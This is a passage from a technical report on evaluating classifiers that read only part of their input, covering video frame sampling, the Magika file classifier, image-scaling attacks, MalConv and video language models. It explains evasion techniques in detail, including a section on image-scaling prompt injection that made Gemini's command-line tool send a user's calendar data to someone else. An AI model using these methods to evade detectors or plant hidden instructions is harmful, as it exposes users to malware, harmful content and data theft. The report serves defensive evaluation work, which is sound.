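Hosseini and colleagues proposed that the service sample frames at random, and they estimated the effect without changing the service. On average, the attacker's pictures make up the same share of the sampled frames whether the attacker places them at regular positions and the service samples at random, or the attacker places them at random and the service samples regularly. The researchers therefore replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second of video and submitted the videos to the existing service.

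The labels stayed mostly the same as for the original videos, and none concerned the inserted picture. At 25 frames per second, this edit changed 8% of the frames, twice as many as in the earlier attack, which had determined every label. But only about five of the 60 frames the service read each minute would have contained the picture. The comparison confirms that the earlier attack worked because of where the pictures were, not how many there were. It is weaker evidence for the defence, since an attacker who expects random sampling might replace many more frames.

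These results describe the service in March and April 2017. Google may have changed the sampling since then, so anyone testing a current video service would have to repeat the experiment.

#### Applying the method to files

A file has far more positions to test than a second of video. Testing a 3 MB file one byte at a time takes three million queries. This may be possible on a local copy of the classifier. Google reports that Magika processes nearly 1,000 files per second on a recent laptop, so the test would take about 50 minutes. For a remote service, replacing whole blocks first is more practical. Blocks of 4,096 bytes would need 733 queries, and the evaluator could then divide only the blocks whose replacement changes the classifier's output.

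The evaluator also needs to check that the edit changed only the intended frames. Video compression often stores a frame as its differences from neighbouring frames, so replacing one frame and saving the video again can slightly alter others. The evaluator can detect this by decoding the saved file and comparing it with the original frame by frame.

### Units that are read without effect

If a system is deterministic, a changed output proves that the edit reached some part of it. If the output stays the same, the classifier may not have received the edited unit, or it may have received it and given the same answer anyway.

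The first Magika model shows how often this can happen. In the architecture that Fratantonio and colleagues describe, the network divides its 1,536 input bytes into 384 chunks of four and calculates 256 features for each chunk. It then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all chunks. At most 256 chunks can supply these values, so at least 128 chunks, or 512 bytes, contribute nothing to the output for a given file. They are still in the read part, because an attacker could change one of them so that it supplies a new largest value, and chunks in the same positions might contribute to the output for a different file.

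An evaluator who tried a few replacement values on one file could easily mistake such bytes for unread ones. Drastic replacements and several dissimilar inputs reduce this risk. Hosseini and colleagues used both. Their images were as different as a car and a building, and they repeated the test on many kinds of video.

It also helps to compare confidence scores as well as labels, because a small edit may lower the score for "PDF" from 0.99 to 0.97 without changing the label. Larger changes can also leave Magika's label the same, because the tool returns a generic label such as "unknown binary data" when the model's score falls below the threshold for the predicted type. The model may then switch from one low-confidence prediction to another without changing that label. Fratantonio and colleagues provide an output format that includes the model's own prediction and score alongside the final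 label, which makes it more useful for difference tests.

### The classifier's read part and the system's

A map of what is read applies only to one component and one kind of output. In the tests by Hosseini and colleagues, putting the car in the second frame of every second did not affect any label, but the service divided the one-minute video into 60 shots because each inserted frame differed from the frames around it. The component that detects shot changes evidently read frames that the labeling component did not.

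That component was also quite sensitive. When the researchers raised every pixel value in a single frame by 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, the service reported a new shot there. They could mostly reproduce its shot changes with a simple program that compared each frame's brightness with the previous frame's. No part of the service seems to have read the soundtrack, since videos with the same pictures and different sound received the same outputs.

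The same distinction matters for Magika, because the scanners it routes files to may examine the middle of a file, which Magika skips. An evaluator can use a map of the part Magika reads to support a claim about how Magika labels a file, but a claim about whether a malicious file gets through also requires knowing what every other component reads and which components will receive the file after an edit.

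The deployed system may not read the same parts of the input as the public code. Since the attack, Google has run a different version of Magika in Gmail, which an evaluator outside the company would need to test separately.

### Checklist

1. Record the versions of both the tool and the model, and check that the system under test really uses them.
2. List every stage that can drop, move or combine data, including decoding, scaling, whitespace removal, tokenisation and padding.
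3. Decide which output the map is for: the model's score, the tool's label or the decision of the whole system.
4. Submit the same input several times, along with trivially different copies, to test whether the system is deterministic.
5. Replace units or blocks with very different content, in several unlike inputs, and compare scores as well as labels.
6. Work out the read part for both the original and the edited input, especially if the edit affects whitespace or length.
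7. Replace everything that the map lists as unread and check that the output stays the same. Then restore it, replace everything listed as read, and check that the output follows the new content.

Several signs suggest that a map is wrong:

- The output changes after an edit in a supposedly unread place. The edit may have moved material into the read part, another component may read that place, or the system may not be deterministic. If none of these explains the change, the map is wrong.
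- The map does not fit the size of the model's input. Three windows of 512 bytes, for example, cannot fill an input of 2,048.
- The output stays the same after the evaluator has replaced everything that the classifier supposedly reads.
- The map predicts the results for one file type, length or frame rate but fails for another.
- Two packages of the same tool give different scores for the same file, which may mean that they contain different models.

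## Choosing what to measure the edit against

An evaluator who has identified which part of the input the classifier reads can divide the number of changes by the size of the whole input or by the size of that part. Only the whole-input fraction depends on how much material the classifier ignores.

### Why the whole-input fraction falls as files grow

Suppose that an input $x$ has $n$ units and that the classifier $f$ reads $m$ of them, at a fixed set of positions $R$. If $x_R$ stands for the units at those positions and $g$ for the model that receives them, then

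$$f(x) = g(x_R)$$

Now suppose that an attacker may replace units, but not insert or delete any, and has found an edited input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong. If some of the changed units lie outside $R$, the attacker can restore their original values. The model still receives the same $m$ units, so its output is still wrong, but the change count is smaller. The smallest successful edit therefore lies entirely inside the read part. If $y$ is the correct label and $k^*$ is the size of that edit, then

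$$k^*(x) = \min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} L_0(x,x') = \min_{z:\,g(z)\ne y} L_0(x_R,z)$$

where $z$ is any sequence of $m$ units. The right-hand side contains the model and the units it receives, but not $n$. The read-part fraction $k^*/m$ is therefore the same however large the rest of the input is, while the whole-input fraction $k^*/n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$.

Suppose changing three bytes of a 3 MB file is enough to fool the first Magika model. Inserting 13.5 MB of filler between the first and middle windows, and another 13.5 MB between the middle and last windows, makes the file 30 MB long but leaves the same bytes at its centre. The model therefore receives the same 1,536 bytes as before, and the same three changes still fool it. The whole-input fraction has dropped from 0.0001% to 0.00001%, although the model has not changed.

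The table gives both fractions for the byte counts from the tests of Magika, taking 1 MB as a million bytes.

| Changed bytes | Of the 1,536 bytes read | Of 1 MB | Of 3 MB | Of 30 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 0.0005% | 0.00017% | 0.000017% |
| 13 | 0.85% | 0.0013% | 0.00043% | 0.000043% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 0.005% | 0.0017% | 0.00017% |

Nasr and colleagues give three bytes as 0.00001% of the file, which matches the 30 MB column. They give a range of 0.1% to 1% for the edit as a fraction of the part the classifier reads. That range covers the first three rows, but not the 50-byte edits they used against the encrypted model.

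With the encrypted model, an evaluator also has to decide whether to count changed bytes before or after encryption. One round of AES spreads each changed byte over four, so 50 changed bytes in the file can become 200 in the network's input, or 13% of it. Counting before encryption makes more sense because the attacker controls the unencrypted bytes.

In a small file, a byte that the model receives twice should still count once. For example, the newer Magika model receives 548 bytes of a 1,500-byte file twice, but the part it reads is still only 1,500 bytes long, and changing one of the repeated bytes is one change.

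The argument above has two limits. First, if the file must remain valid, a change in the part the classifier reads may require another in the unread part, for instance to a checksum. Restoring the unread bytes would then break the file, so the smallest valid edit can include some of them. Second, the argument assumes that bytes keep their positions, but an insertion shifts the bytes after it.

The same reasoning applies to L2 and L-infinity, because restoring an unread pixel never increases either distance. It does not apply to distances averaged over the whole input, which fall as $n$ grows.

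### Which measure suits which question

The change count is the natural choice for comparing attacks on one model, or defences that read the same amount of input, but it is only a rough measure of effort.

An evaluator needs the read-part fraction to judge how sensitive a model is. If changing 0.2% of what the model received was enough to change the label, the model is fragile. If the attacker replaced all of it, even a perfect model would have given the wrong label for the full input. In that case the weakness is in the sampling, and retraining the model would not help. Hosseini and colleagues showed this with Google's video service by putting a new picture in every frame it read.

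The whole-input fraction is useful when a person or another program examines the entire input. It roughly indicates how much of the original is left, and so whether a person might notice the edit or a file-comparison tool would still match the edited file to the original. It does not measure the model's robustness. With image downscaling, for example, a person usually looks at the whole picture while the model receives only a small part of it.

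### Image downscaling

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a 4 × 4 image to illustrate the basic problem. A program shrinks the image to 2 × 2 by copying four of its pixels and ignoring the other twelve. Anyone who controls the image can make the four pixels show one thing and the twelve another.

#### Which pixels each method uses

If a program shrinks a photograph from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224, each pixel of the small image corresponds to a 10 × 10 block of pixels in the photograph.

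- *Nearest-neighbour scaling* copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 99. It reads 50,176 of about five million pixels, or 1%.
- *Bilinear scaling* takes a weighted average of the four pixels closest to the sampling point, as Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, explains. If the point lies in the middle of the block, between the fifth and sixth rows and columns, all four count equally and the program reads 4%.
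- *Area scaling* averages all 100 pixels in each block, so it reads the whole photograph.

Bilinear scaling can read less than 4% because some of its four weights can be zero. If the sampling point falls exactly on a pixel, that pixel has all the weight. Quiring and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on detection that this happens in two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, when the scaling ratio is an odd whole number. A 2,016 × 2,016 photograph has a ratio of nine, so bilinear scaling reads only one pixel in 81, or 1.2%. An attacker who can choose the image size can take advantage of this.

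Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general limit. Scaling programs work by moving a small window, the *kernel*, across the image in steps and combining the pixels under it. If the kernel is $\sigma$ pixels wide and each step is $\beta$ pixels long, where $\beta$ is the scaling ratio, then the share $r$ of pixels that the program uses satisfies

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

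with $h$ and $v$ for the horizontal and vertical directions. When the steps are longer than the kernel is wide, the program skips the pixels in between. The share falls with the square of the ratio, so doubling the width and height of the photograph cuts it to a quarter.

The researchers listed the kernel widths they found in the source code of three libraries. At a ratio of ten, these widths give the following upper limits on the share of the input that is read.

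| Scaling method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Lanczos | 64% | not available | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pillow differs because its kernels, apart from nearest-neighbour, widen as the downscaling ratio grows. An evaluator therefore needs to know the library, as well as that the method is "bilinear", to work out which part of the image is read. The same network could receive data from 4% of a photograph in one program and from all of it in another. These versions are several years old, so an evaluator should check the version in use.

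#### How one photograph can become another

An attacker can replace just the pixels that the program reads with those of an unrelated picture. With nearest-neighbour scaling and a ratio of ten, each block of 100 pixels then has one from the hidden picture and 99 from the visible one. A person looking at the photograph from a normal distance roughly averages each block, so the hidden picture contributes about 1% of what they see. The model receives only the hidden picture, because the program copies that one pixel and discards the rest.

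This edit is large by the change count, because it replaces 50,176 pixels. Those pixels make up 1% of the photograph and 100% of the part the classifier reads. In a sense the classifier makes no mistake, because it correctly labels the picture it was given. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even against a network immune to ordinary adversarial examples.

Lohn tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. He resized each to 2,000 × 2,000 pixels and hid another of the photographs in it, taking up at most 9% of the resized photograph's pixels. He designed the hidden pictures for Inception, a network that receives 299 × 299 pixels. He then gave the same files to a second network, VGG16, which receives 224 × 224.

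| Share of files for which the first choice was right | Inception, visible picture | Inception, hidden picture | VGG16, visible picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.9% | – | 71.3% |
| With a hidden picture | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% |
| With a hidden picture, using antialiasing | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% |

Inception labelled the hidden pictures about as accurately as it normally labels photographs. VGG16 never gave the hidden picture's label as its first choice, because shrinking to 224 × 224 uses different pixels from shrinking to Inception's input size. Its accuracy on the visible pictures still halved, because stray pixels from the hidden ones ended up in its input. The read part depends on the network's input size as well as on the photograph and the scaling method, so one file can have a different read-part fraction for each network. Lohn made one photograph that showed a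 sloth at full size, a shark when shrunk for Inception and a boat when shrunk for VGG16.

*Antialiasing*, in the last row, makes the program average over more pixels. It lowered Inception's accuracy on the original photographs by about two percentage points, and it can be far slower on large images.

#### A whole-image measure of similarity

Quiring and colleagues tested in two ways whether the visible picture still looked normal. In one test, 36 participants said what they could see in the edited images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden pictures once the ratio exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants always noticed the hidden pictures, because the attacker had to change so much of the photograph.

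The other was the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a common measure of image similarity:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (A_i-S_i)^2}$$

Here $S$ is the original photograph, $A$ is the edited one, $I_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole image. The researchers counted a value above 25 decibels as a strong match and a value below 15 decibels as a failed attack.

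Because of the $N$, PSNR depends on the image size in the same way as the whole-input fraction. Suppose every changed pixel differs from the original by 85 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker changes all the pixels, the PSNR is about 9.5 decibels. If the attacker changes one pixel in 100, it is about 29.5 decibels, which indicates a strong match. But with nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of ten, the model's input could differ from the original by the same amount in both cases. PSNR was a reasonable choice for the researchers, who wanted to know whether people would notice the edit, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model's input had changed only slightly.

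#### Scaling methods and filters that prevent the attack

The simplest defence is to read the whole image, as area scaling does. Quiring and colleagues tried to attack area scaling by changing as few pixels as possible. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label, but the attack had to change around half of the pixels in most images and at least 28% in every image. The hidden picture became visible every time, even when the attacker could choose the most suitable photograph to hide it in.

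If area scaling blurs the image too much, a *median filter* can repair the pixels that the program will read by replacing each one with the median of the unread pixels around it. To control a median, an attacker has to change about half of those neighbours. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, and the network recovered its original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. On unedited images, filtering left the network's answer unchanged about 99% of the time. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the neighbouring pixels before they had much success, and changing even 20% left obvious marks.

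Xiao and colleagues suggested bicubic scaling as safer. That advice holds for Pillow but not for OpenCV or TensorFlow, where the kernel is only four pixels wide and participants mostly failed to notice hidden pictures at high scaling ratios.

These defences stop an attacker from substituting one picture for another. They don't make the network itself more robust, so an attacker can still make small changes across the whole photograph, as in ordinary research on adversarial examples.

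#### Why some detectors miss small changes

A detector can also miss an edit because it uses the wrong denominator. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used scaling to hide a *backdoor*, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular label during training. The pattern was a black square in one corner that appeared only after the program shrank the image. They tried two existing detectors, which shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares how often each brightness value occurs, and the other compares how pixels of equal brightness are spread over the image. Both failed because the square was too small relative to the whole image to change these statistics much, although it was enough to determine the network's answer.

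Quiring and colleagues (2023) built detectors that check only the places where a scaling attack would leave traces. The attack replaces pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum (a description of the image as a sum of waves). Their frequency-based detectors found every attack that replaced the whole scaled image and 90% of those that changed only a small area. Their pixel-based detectors, which compare pixels directly, found at least three quarters of the small changes. Attackers who knew about the detectors could defeat the frequency-based ones but not the pixel-based ones, so the researchers recommend using both.

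#### Deployed systems, 2019 to 2026

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful scaling attacks on image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, even though the services kept their scaling methods secret. More recent work concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. An attacker can hide written instructions in an image that become legible only when the system shrinks it. These models don't choose from a fixed set of labels, but the problem has the same cause.

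The security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that this worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI product. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to someone else after the user uploaded an apparently harmless picture. The attack also required a setting that let the tool act without asking for confirmation. The testers first had to submit test patterns and examine the distortions to work out how each system scaled images.

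*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash for an attack that adapts to the model's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 58.75% across four commercial models, on a fixed set of 300 cases. But in its tests of agents that browse the web, only about 4% followed the instructions in the hidden text, so getting text into the part of the input that a system reads does not guarantee that the system will act on it.

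Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing users the picture that the model receives.

#### When scaling averages the pixels

The read-part fraction works well when a program selects pixels and less well when it averages them. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in every block of 100 from black to white. If the program uses nearest-neighbour scaling and copies exactly those pixels, the read-part fraction is 100% and the small image turns completely white. If it uses area scaling, it reads every pixel, so the fraction is 1%. Every pixel of the small image still changes, but only by 2.55 on the 255-point scale.

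In the second case, it is better to shrink both versions and measure the L2 or L-infinity distance between the results. Li and Chen (2022) do something similar in *Adversarial RAW*, in their attack on camera images. They divide the squared change to the large image by the number of pixels in that image, and the squared error in the small image by the number in the small one. An evaluator could report two such figures, one for what a person would see and one for what the model receives.

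### Insertions and shifting windows

An insertion moves everything after it, so different material can end up in the read part. Suppose an attacker adds 1,024 bytes to the front of a 3 MB file, and consider the three windows of the first Magika model:

- The first window now contains 512 of the added bytes and none of the original ones.
- The middle window contains the 512 original bytes that came just before its old contents. The file's contents have moved by 1,024 bytes but its centre by only 512, so the window has slipped back by 512 bytes relative to the contents.
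- The last window is unchanged.

The edit distance is 1,024, or 0.03% of the file. A position-by-position comparison could count nearly all three million positions as changed. The model received new material in two of its three windows, or 67% of its input, and neither number measures that change. The attacker wrote only half of the new material, and the other half was already in the part of the file that the model did not read before the edit.

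In the newer Magika model, the same insertion would replace the first of the two windows and leave the last unchanged, so 50% of the input would change.

The place of the insertion matters too. If the attacker adds the 1,024 bytes between the first and middle windows, far from both, the model receives none of them. But the middle window still shifts by 512 bytes, and its contents change completely. The $f(x) = g(x_R)$ argument does not cover this case, because the positions the model reads no longer hold the same bytes. The filler in the earlier 30 MB example had no effect only because equal amounts went in on either side of the centre.

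Even within a window, the two ways of counting can give different results. Inserting one byte at the front of a file may change all 512 positions of the first window, although the old and new windows are only two edits apart. Some models will be more sensitive to such a shift than others. The first Magika model groups its input into chunks of four bytes, so a shift of one byte alters every chunk in the window. A shift of four bytes moves most chunks intact and probably matters less.

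For insertions and deletions, it makes sense to report the edit distance between the two files and, separately, how much the model's input changes. The evaluator can save the list of bytes the model receives from each file and count the positions that differ. If most of the bytes have only shifted position, the edit distance between the two lists is also worth reporting.

### Comparing files, images and video

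Dividing by the read part removes the effect of unread material, but the percentages are arguably still not comparable across different kinds of input. Nasr and colleagues describe edits to 0.1% to 1% of Magika's input as "in line with other adversarial attacks", but don't name those attacks. Many attacks on images change every pixel slightly, so they edit close to 100% of the read part even though the change is invisible.

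The units also differ in how much information each can hold. Changing three of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads is proportionally the same as changing 98 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. But there are about $10^{16}$ ways to change three of those bytes, and more than $10^{1000}$ ways to change 98 colour pixels, each of which can take any of 16.8 million values. The same percentage therefore gives an attacker far more choice in the image. Replacing one video frame in 60 is a different kind of edit again, because a single frame can hold a whole picture.

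A similar problem can arise between two models that read the same kind of unit. Suppose a designer makes a classifier read another 10,000 bytes and the network learns to ignore them. The read-part fraction of a three-byte attack falls from 0.2% to 0.03%, although the model is exactly as easy to fool. The ignored bytes count toward the read part, so they dilute the fraction as unread bytes did in the earlier case.

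The objection is right, so evaluators should not rank a file classifier against an image classifier by their percentages. The read-part fraction still shows whether an attack changed a little of the model's input or nearly all of it, and it is useful for comparing tests of one model on inputs of different sizes. An evaluator comparing two models that read different amounts should report the change count and the size of the read part along with the fraction, so that readers can see whether a lower percentage comes from a smaller edit or a larger read part.

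For comparisons across different kinds of input, it may be more informative to measure how much more damaging a deliberate edit is than a random one. The evaluator replaces randomly chosen units in the read part with random values and counts how many replacements cause the same error rate as the attack. If an attack needs three bytes and random replacement needs 300, the ratio is 100, whatever the unit. The ratio would be only a rough guide because it depends on how the evaluator draws the random values, but unread material would not affect it.

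## Edits in the part that is not read

An attacker can also make a classifier wrong without changing anything it reads. Suppose a classifier labels videos from one frame per second, and someone replaces all the other frames of a cartoon with a violent film. The correct label has changed, but the classifier receives the same frames and still outputs "cartoon". This error is an *omission*. The Google video service that Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2017 also labeled videos from one frame per second, so it was vulnerable to the same edit.

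In an adversarial example, the output changes although the correct label doesn't. An omission is the reverse. Let $r(x)$ be the data that the model receives from an input $x$, $f(x)$ the classifier's output and $O(x)$ the correct label. If the classifier gets $x$ right, then for an edited input $x'$:

$$\text{adversarial example:}\quad O(x') = O(x),\quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

$$\text{omission:}\quad O(x') \ne O(x),\quad r(x') = r(x)$$

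The output depends only on $r(x)$, so $f(x') = f(x)$ in the second case. A test that counts changed outputs will therefore never find an omission.

The same file can be an omission or an adversarial example, depending on which original it is compared with. Suppose a malware detector reads only the first 2 MB of a file, which are harmless, and malicious code follows. If the original was a harmless program and someone added the code, the detector's output should have changed but didn't, which is an omission. If the original was malicious and someone put harmless material in front of it, the output changed although the file was still malicious, which makes it an adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about image classifiers. An evaluator who starts only from known malware will describe every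 such file as an adversarial example and may not notice that the detector failed because it didn't read the whole file.

### Excessive invariance

A classifier is *invariant* to a change if the change leaves its output the same. Some invariance is desirable, because moving a dog a few pixels to the left in an image doesn't change the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term *excessive invariance* when a classifier is invariant to changes that matter to the label.

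Researchers have built images that look like one photograph but get exactly the same scores, over all 1,000 classes, as a different photograph, even from networks that read every pixel. They mention subsampling inside a network, which discards values, as one reason different inputs can become alike in the later layers. Partial reading also discards values, but before the first layer.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied how defences against one error affect the other. They automatically edited 100 handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit. The edits worked on 55 of them, meaning that at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit, and changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. On the edits that changed people's answers, an undefended network matched those answers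 80% of the time. A network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched them only 38% of the time, because it also resisted small edits that changed the digit people saw.

The researchers also tested a model with a *certificate*, a proof that no edit up to a stated size can change the output on a given input. For 87% of the test images, the proof covered changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One researcher then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, aiming to turn each into another digit. The model's output matched the human judges' labels on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same output even for images that no longer showed the same digit.

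No edit to the unread part of the input, whatever its size, can change a partial reader's prediction, so the classifier has a robustness certificate for that whole part without any special training. By this standard, a classifier that reads nothing would be perfectly robust. A claim of robustness to such edits therefore has very little value unless the correct label also stays the same.

Training can reduce invariance that a model has learned. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, got somewhat better agreement with people by training on shifted and rotated digits. But training can't help with content that never reaches the model.

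### One limit for each part

Evaluators often set a single limit on the total size of an edit. A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, of which a model might read 16. A 1% limit lets an attacker change 36 frames, enough to replace all 16 that the model reads, so it hardly restricts edits to those frames. But it rules out a four-second violent clip between two of them, because the clip takes up 120 frames, or 3.3% of the video.

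No other limit solves the problem. Raising it to 4% would admit the clip but still leave the part the classifier reads unprotected. Keeping half of the sampled frames intact would require a limit of eight frames, about a quarter of a second of video.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a more general form of this difficulty. Two edits to a photograph can have the same L2 size even when one replaces a bird with a pineapple and the other adds noise that nobody notices. They prove that finding a distance under which label-preserving edits are always smaller than label-changing ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Partial reading is an easier case, because a map of the read part shows exactly which positions the classifier ignores.

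It makes more sense to set one limit for the read part and, for the unread part, no limit except validity. The attacker may then submit any valid input $x'$ for which

$$D(r(x), r(x')) \le k$$

where $k$ might be five changed bytes out of 1,536. Because $r$ is the data that the model actually receives, this also covers insertions that shift material into or out of the read part. The evaluator can use these rules for two tests.

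The first looks for adversarial examples that make at most $k$ changes to the model's input and keep the correct label the same. Changes in the unread part matter here only as repairs that keep the file valid, such as a new checksum.

The second test looks for omissions. The part the model reads must stay exactly the same while the correct label changes. Because the output cannot change, the test needs no search for clever edits. The attack always succeeds if content that changes the label fits into the unread part. A 100% success rate is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to report the longest unread stretch and the chance that randomly placed content of a given size misses the part the model reads.

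Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of label-changing edits for a good reason. Without a limit, an attacker could replace an 8 with an image of any other digit that the model already mistakes for an 8, which would only rediscover an ordinary mistake. Requiring the data the model reads to stay the same largely prevents this, because that data is rarely identical for two unrelated inputs. Their definition also requires the edited image to have a recognisable label, and the equivalent requirement for a program is that it still runs.

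Skipping part of the input matters more for some labels than for others. A single malicious function makes a whole program malicious, and one violent scene may be enough to make a video violent, so the content that decides the label can be anywhere. A file's type usually depends on its overall structure, much of which is visible at the beginning or end. Not reading the middle of a file is therefore a smaller problem for Magika than it would be for a malware detector, though disk images and similar formats may be an exception.

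### MalConv and the 2 MB limit

MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and classifies the program as malicious or benign. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed it to process about two million bytes at once. They wanted to cover whole files because attackers commonly inject malware into normal programs, and most of such a file looks harmless. They had also tried training on random pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Those models were up to 95% accurate, but often only 65% to 80% accurate on new files. Averaging the predictions for several random pieces of a file did not help.

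The limit of about 2 MB was due to memory, since training took 128 GB across eight graphics processors. Other groups that used the design cut the input further. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020) list versions with limits of 1 MB, 512 KB and 100 KB in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*. Reports of the original limit also differ. Holt and Raff (2024) put it at one million bytes in *Malware Bytes*, a look back at a decade of this work. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the name "MalConv" how much of a file a particular copy reads.

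In 2020, Raff and colleagues called the cut-off "a serious limitation", because malware authors try to avoid detection and could place the malicious code beyond the cut-off. This also weakened a 2019 defence by Fleshman and colleagues, which protected MalConv against known evasion attacks, with some loss of accuracy, but not against code that the network never received.

Large files are common enough for this to matter. In Ember2018, a collection of 800,000 Windows programs for training and testing malware detectors, 14.2% of the files exceed 2 MB. The largest is 271 MB, so the original MalConv would read less than 1% of it.

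### Harmful clips in videos

A *video language model* takes a video and a question and answers in text. If people rely on its summary instead of watching the video, they may not learn about a scene that the model missed. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested five such models on 200 videos. They added violent, criminal or pornographic material to each video in one of three ways:

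- A four-second clip replaced part of the video at a random place.
- A small version of the clip played in the bottom right corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4% of its area.
- The clip covered every frame at 50% opacity.

The researchers made these edits without access to the models and did not adapt the edits to the models' answers. They asked each model whether the video contained the relevant kind of material, and counted a "no" as a failure. The table gives each model's failure rate, averaged over the three kinds of material.

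| Model | Four-second clip | Corner picture | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Cao and colleagues call all of these failures omissions. Under this report's narrower definition, only a clip that falls between the sampled frames counts as an omission, because the corner picture and the overlay are in every frame.

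#### How much the sampling explains

The researchers illustrate the effect of sampling with a two-minute video of 3,600 frames, from which a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames, leaving 15 gaps of eight seconds. They point out that a four-second clip can fit inside a gap. A clip placed at random fits only if it starts in the first half of a gap. If it starts in the second half, it includes the next sampled frame. Sampling alone therefore misses the clip about half the time.

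More generally, if a video lasts $L$ seconds, the clip lasts $t$ seconds and the model takes $N$ evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, the chance of missing the clip is

$$P = \max\left(0,\ \frac{L - (N-1)\,t}{L - t}\right)$$

For a four-second clip in a two-minute video this gives:

| Frames read | Gap between frames | Chance of missing the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 seconds | 93% |
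| 8 | 17 seconds | 79% |
| 16 | 8 seconds | 52% |
| 32 | 3.9 seconds | 0% |
| one per second | 1 second | 0% |

Longer test videos could explain a higher failure rate. For 16 frames to miss 93% of the clips, the videos would have to last over 13 minutes. Cao and colleagues took their videos from a collection that, according to *LLaVA-Video* (2024), contains "longer, untrimmed videos". But the nine test videos whose lengths they list run from 1:34 to 2:39, so 16 frames would have a 38% to 64% chance of catching the clip. They chose those nine to illustrate another problem, so the nine may not be typical. Still, they say they picked a four-second clip to suit "minute-long videos", and in a one-minute video the 16 frames would be four seconds apart and would catch nearly every clip.

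Cao and colleagues support that choice with a simulation in which 16 sampled frames included at most one frame of any clip shorter than 6% of the video. But one frame is enough for the model to receive part of the clip. If this happened with about half of the clips, the models must have answered "no" to at least 85% of the videos containing those clips.

The models read different numbers of frames, so the sampling explanation is even weaker for some of them. The researchers list LLaVA-Video at one frame per second. If they tested it at that rate, it received about four frames of each clip and still failed 95% of the time. They list VideoLLaMA2 at 8 or 16 frames and ShareGPT4Video at 16 key frames, which it selects instead of sampling at even intervals. LLaVA-NeXT-Video can read between 4 and 64 frames, and at the lowest setting, sampling could account for most of its failures.

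#### Other causes

The researchers name two further causes, one of which is compression within each frame. A model divides a frame into patches, represents each as a visual token, and merges neighbouring tokens, for example from a 14 × 14 grid to a 7 × 7 grid. This can erase small details, which may explain many of the failures with the corner picture.

The other explanation is that the part of the model that writes the answer makes too little use of what the visual part has recognised. The researchers compared LLaVA-Video with SigLIP, the image encoder inside it, on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos for each kind of material. The two did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones than SigLIP did. The overlay results also fit this explanation, because neither gaps between frames nor a small picture size can account for them.

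Some models may also tend to answer "no" to such questions. LLaVA-Video probably doesn't, because its failure rate fell below 20% when the added picture took up half the frame's width and height. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video hardly responded to larger pictures, but they were tested only with pictures up to 30% of the width and height. Showing each model the harmful clips on their own would help settle this.

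A "yes" is not always good evidence either. When the researchers asked for details, LLaVA-Video or another model sometimes described a harmless scene, and once placed the event at 102:58 in a 2:39 video.

An evaluator can separate these causes by recording which frames the model received. The evaluator can then report the share of videos in which no sampled frame showed the clip, which measures the sampling, and the model's failure rate on the remaining videos.

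### When edits in the unread part need a limit

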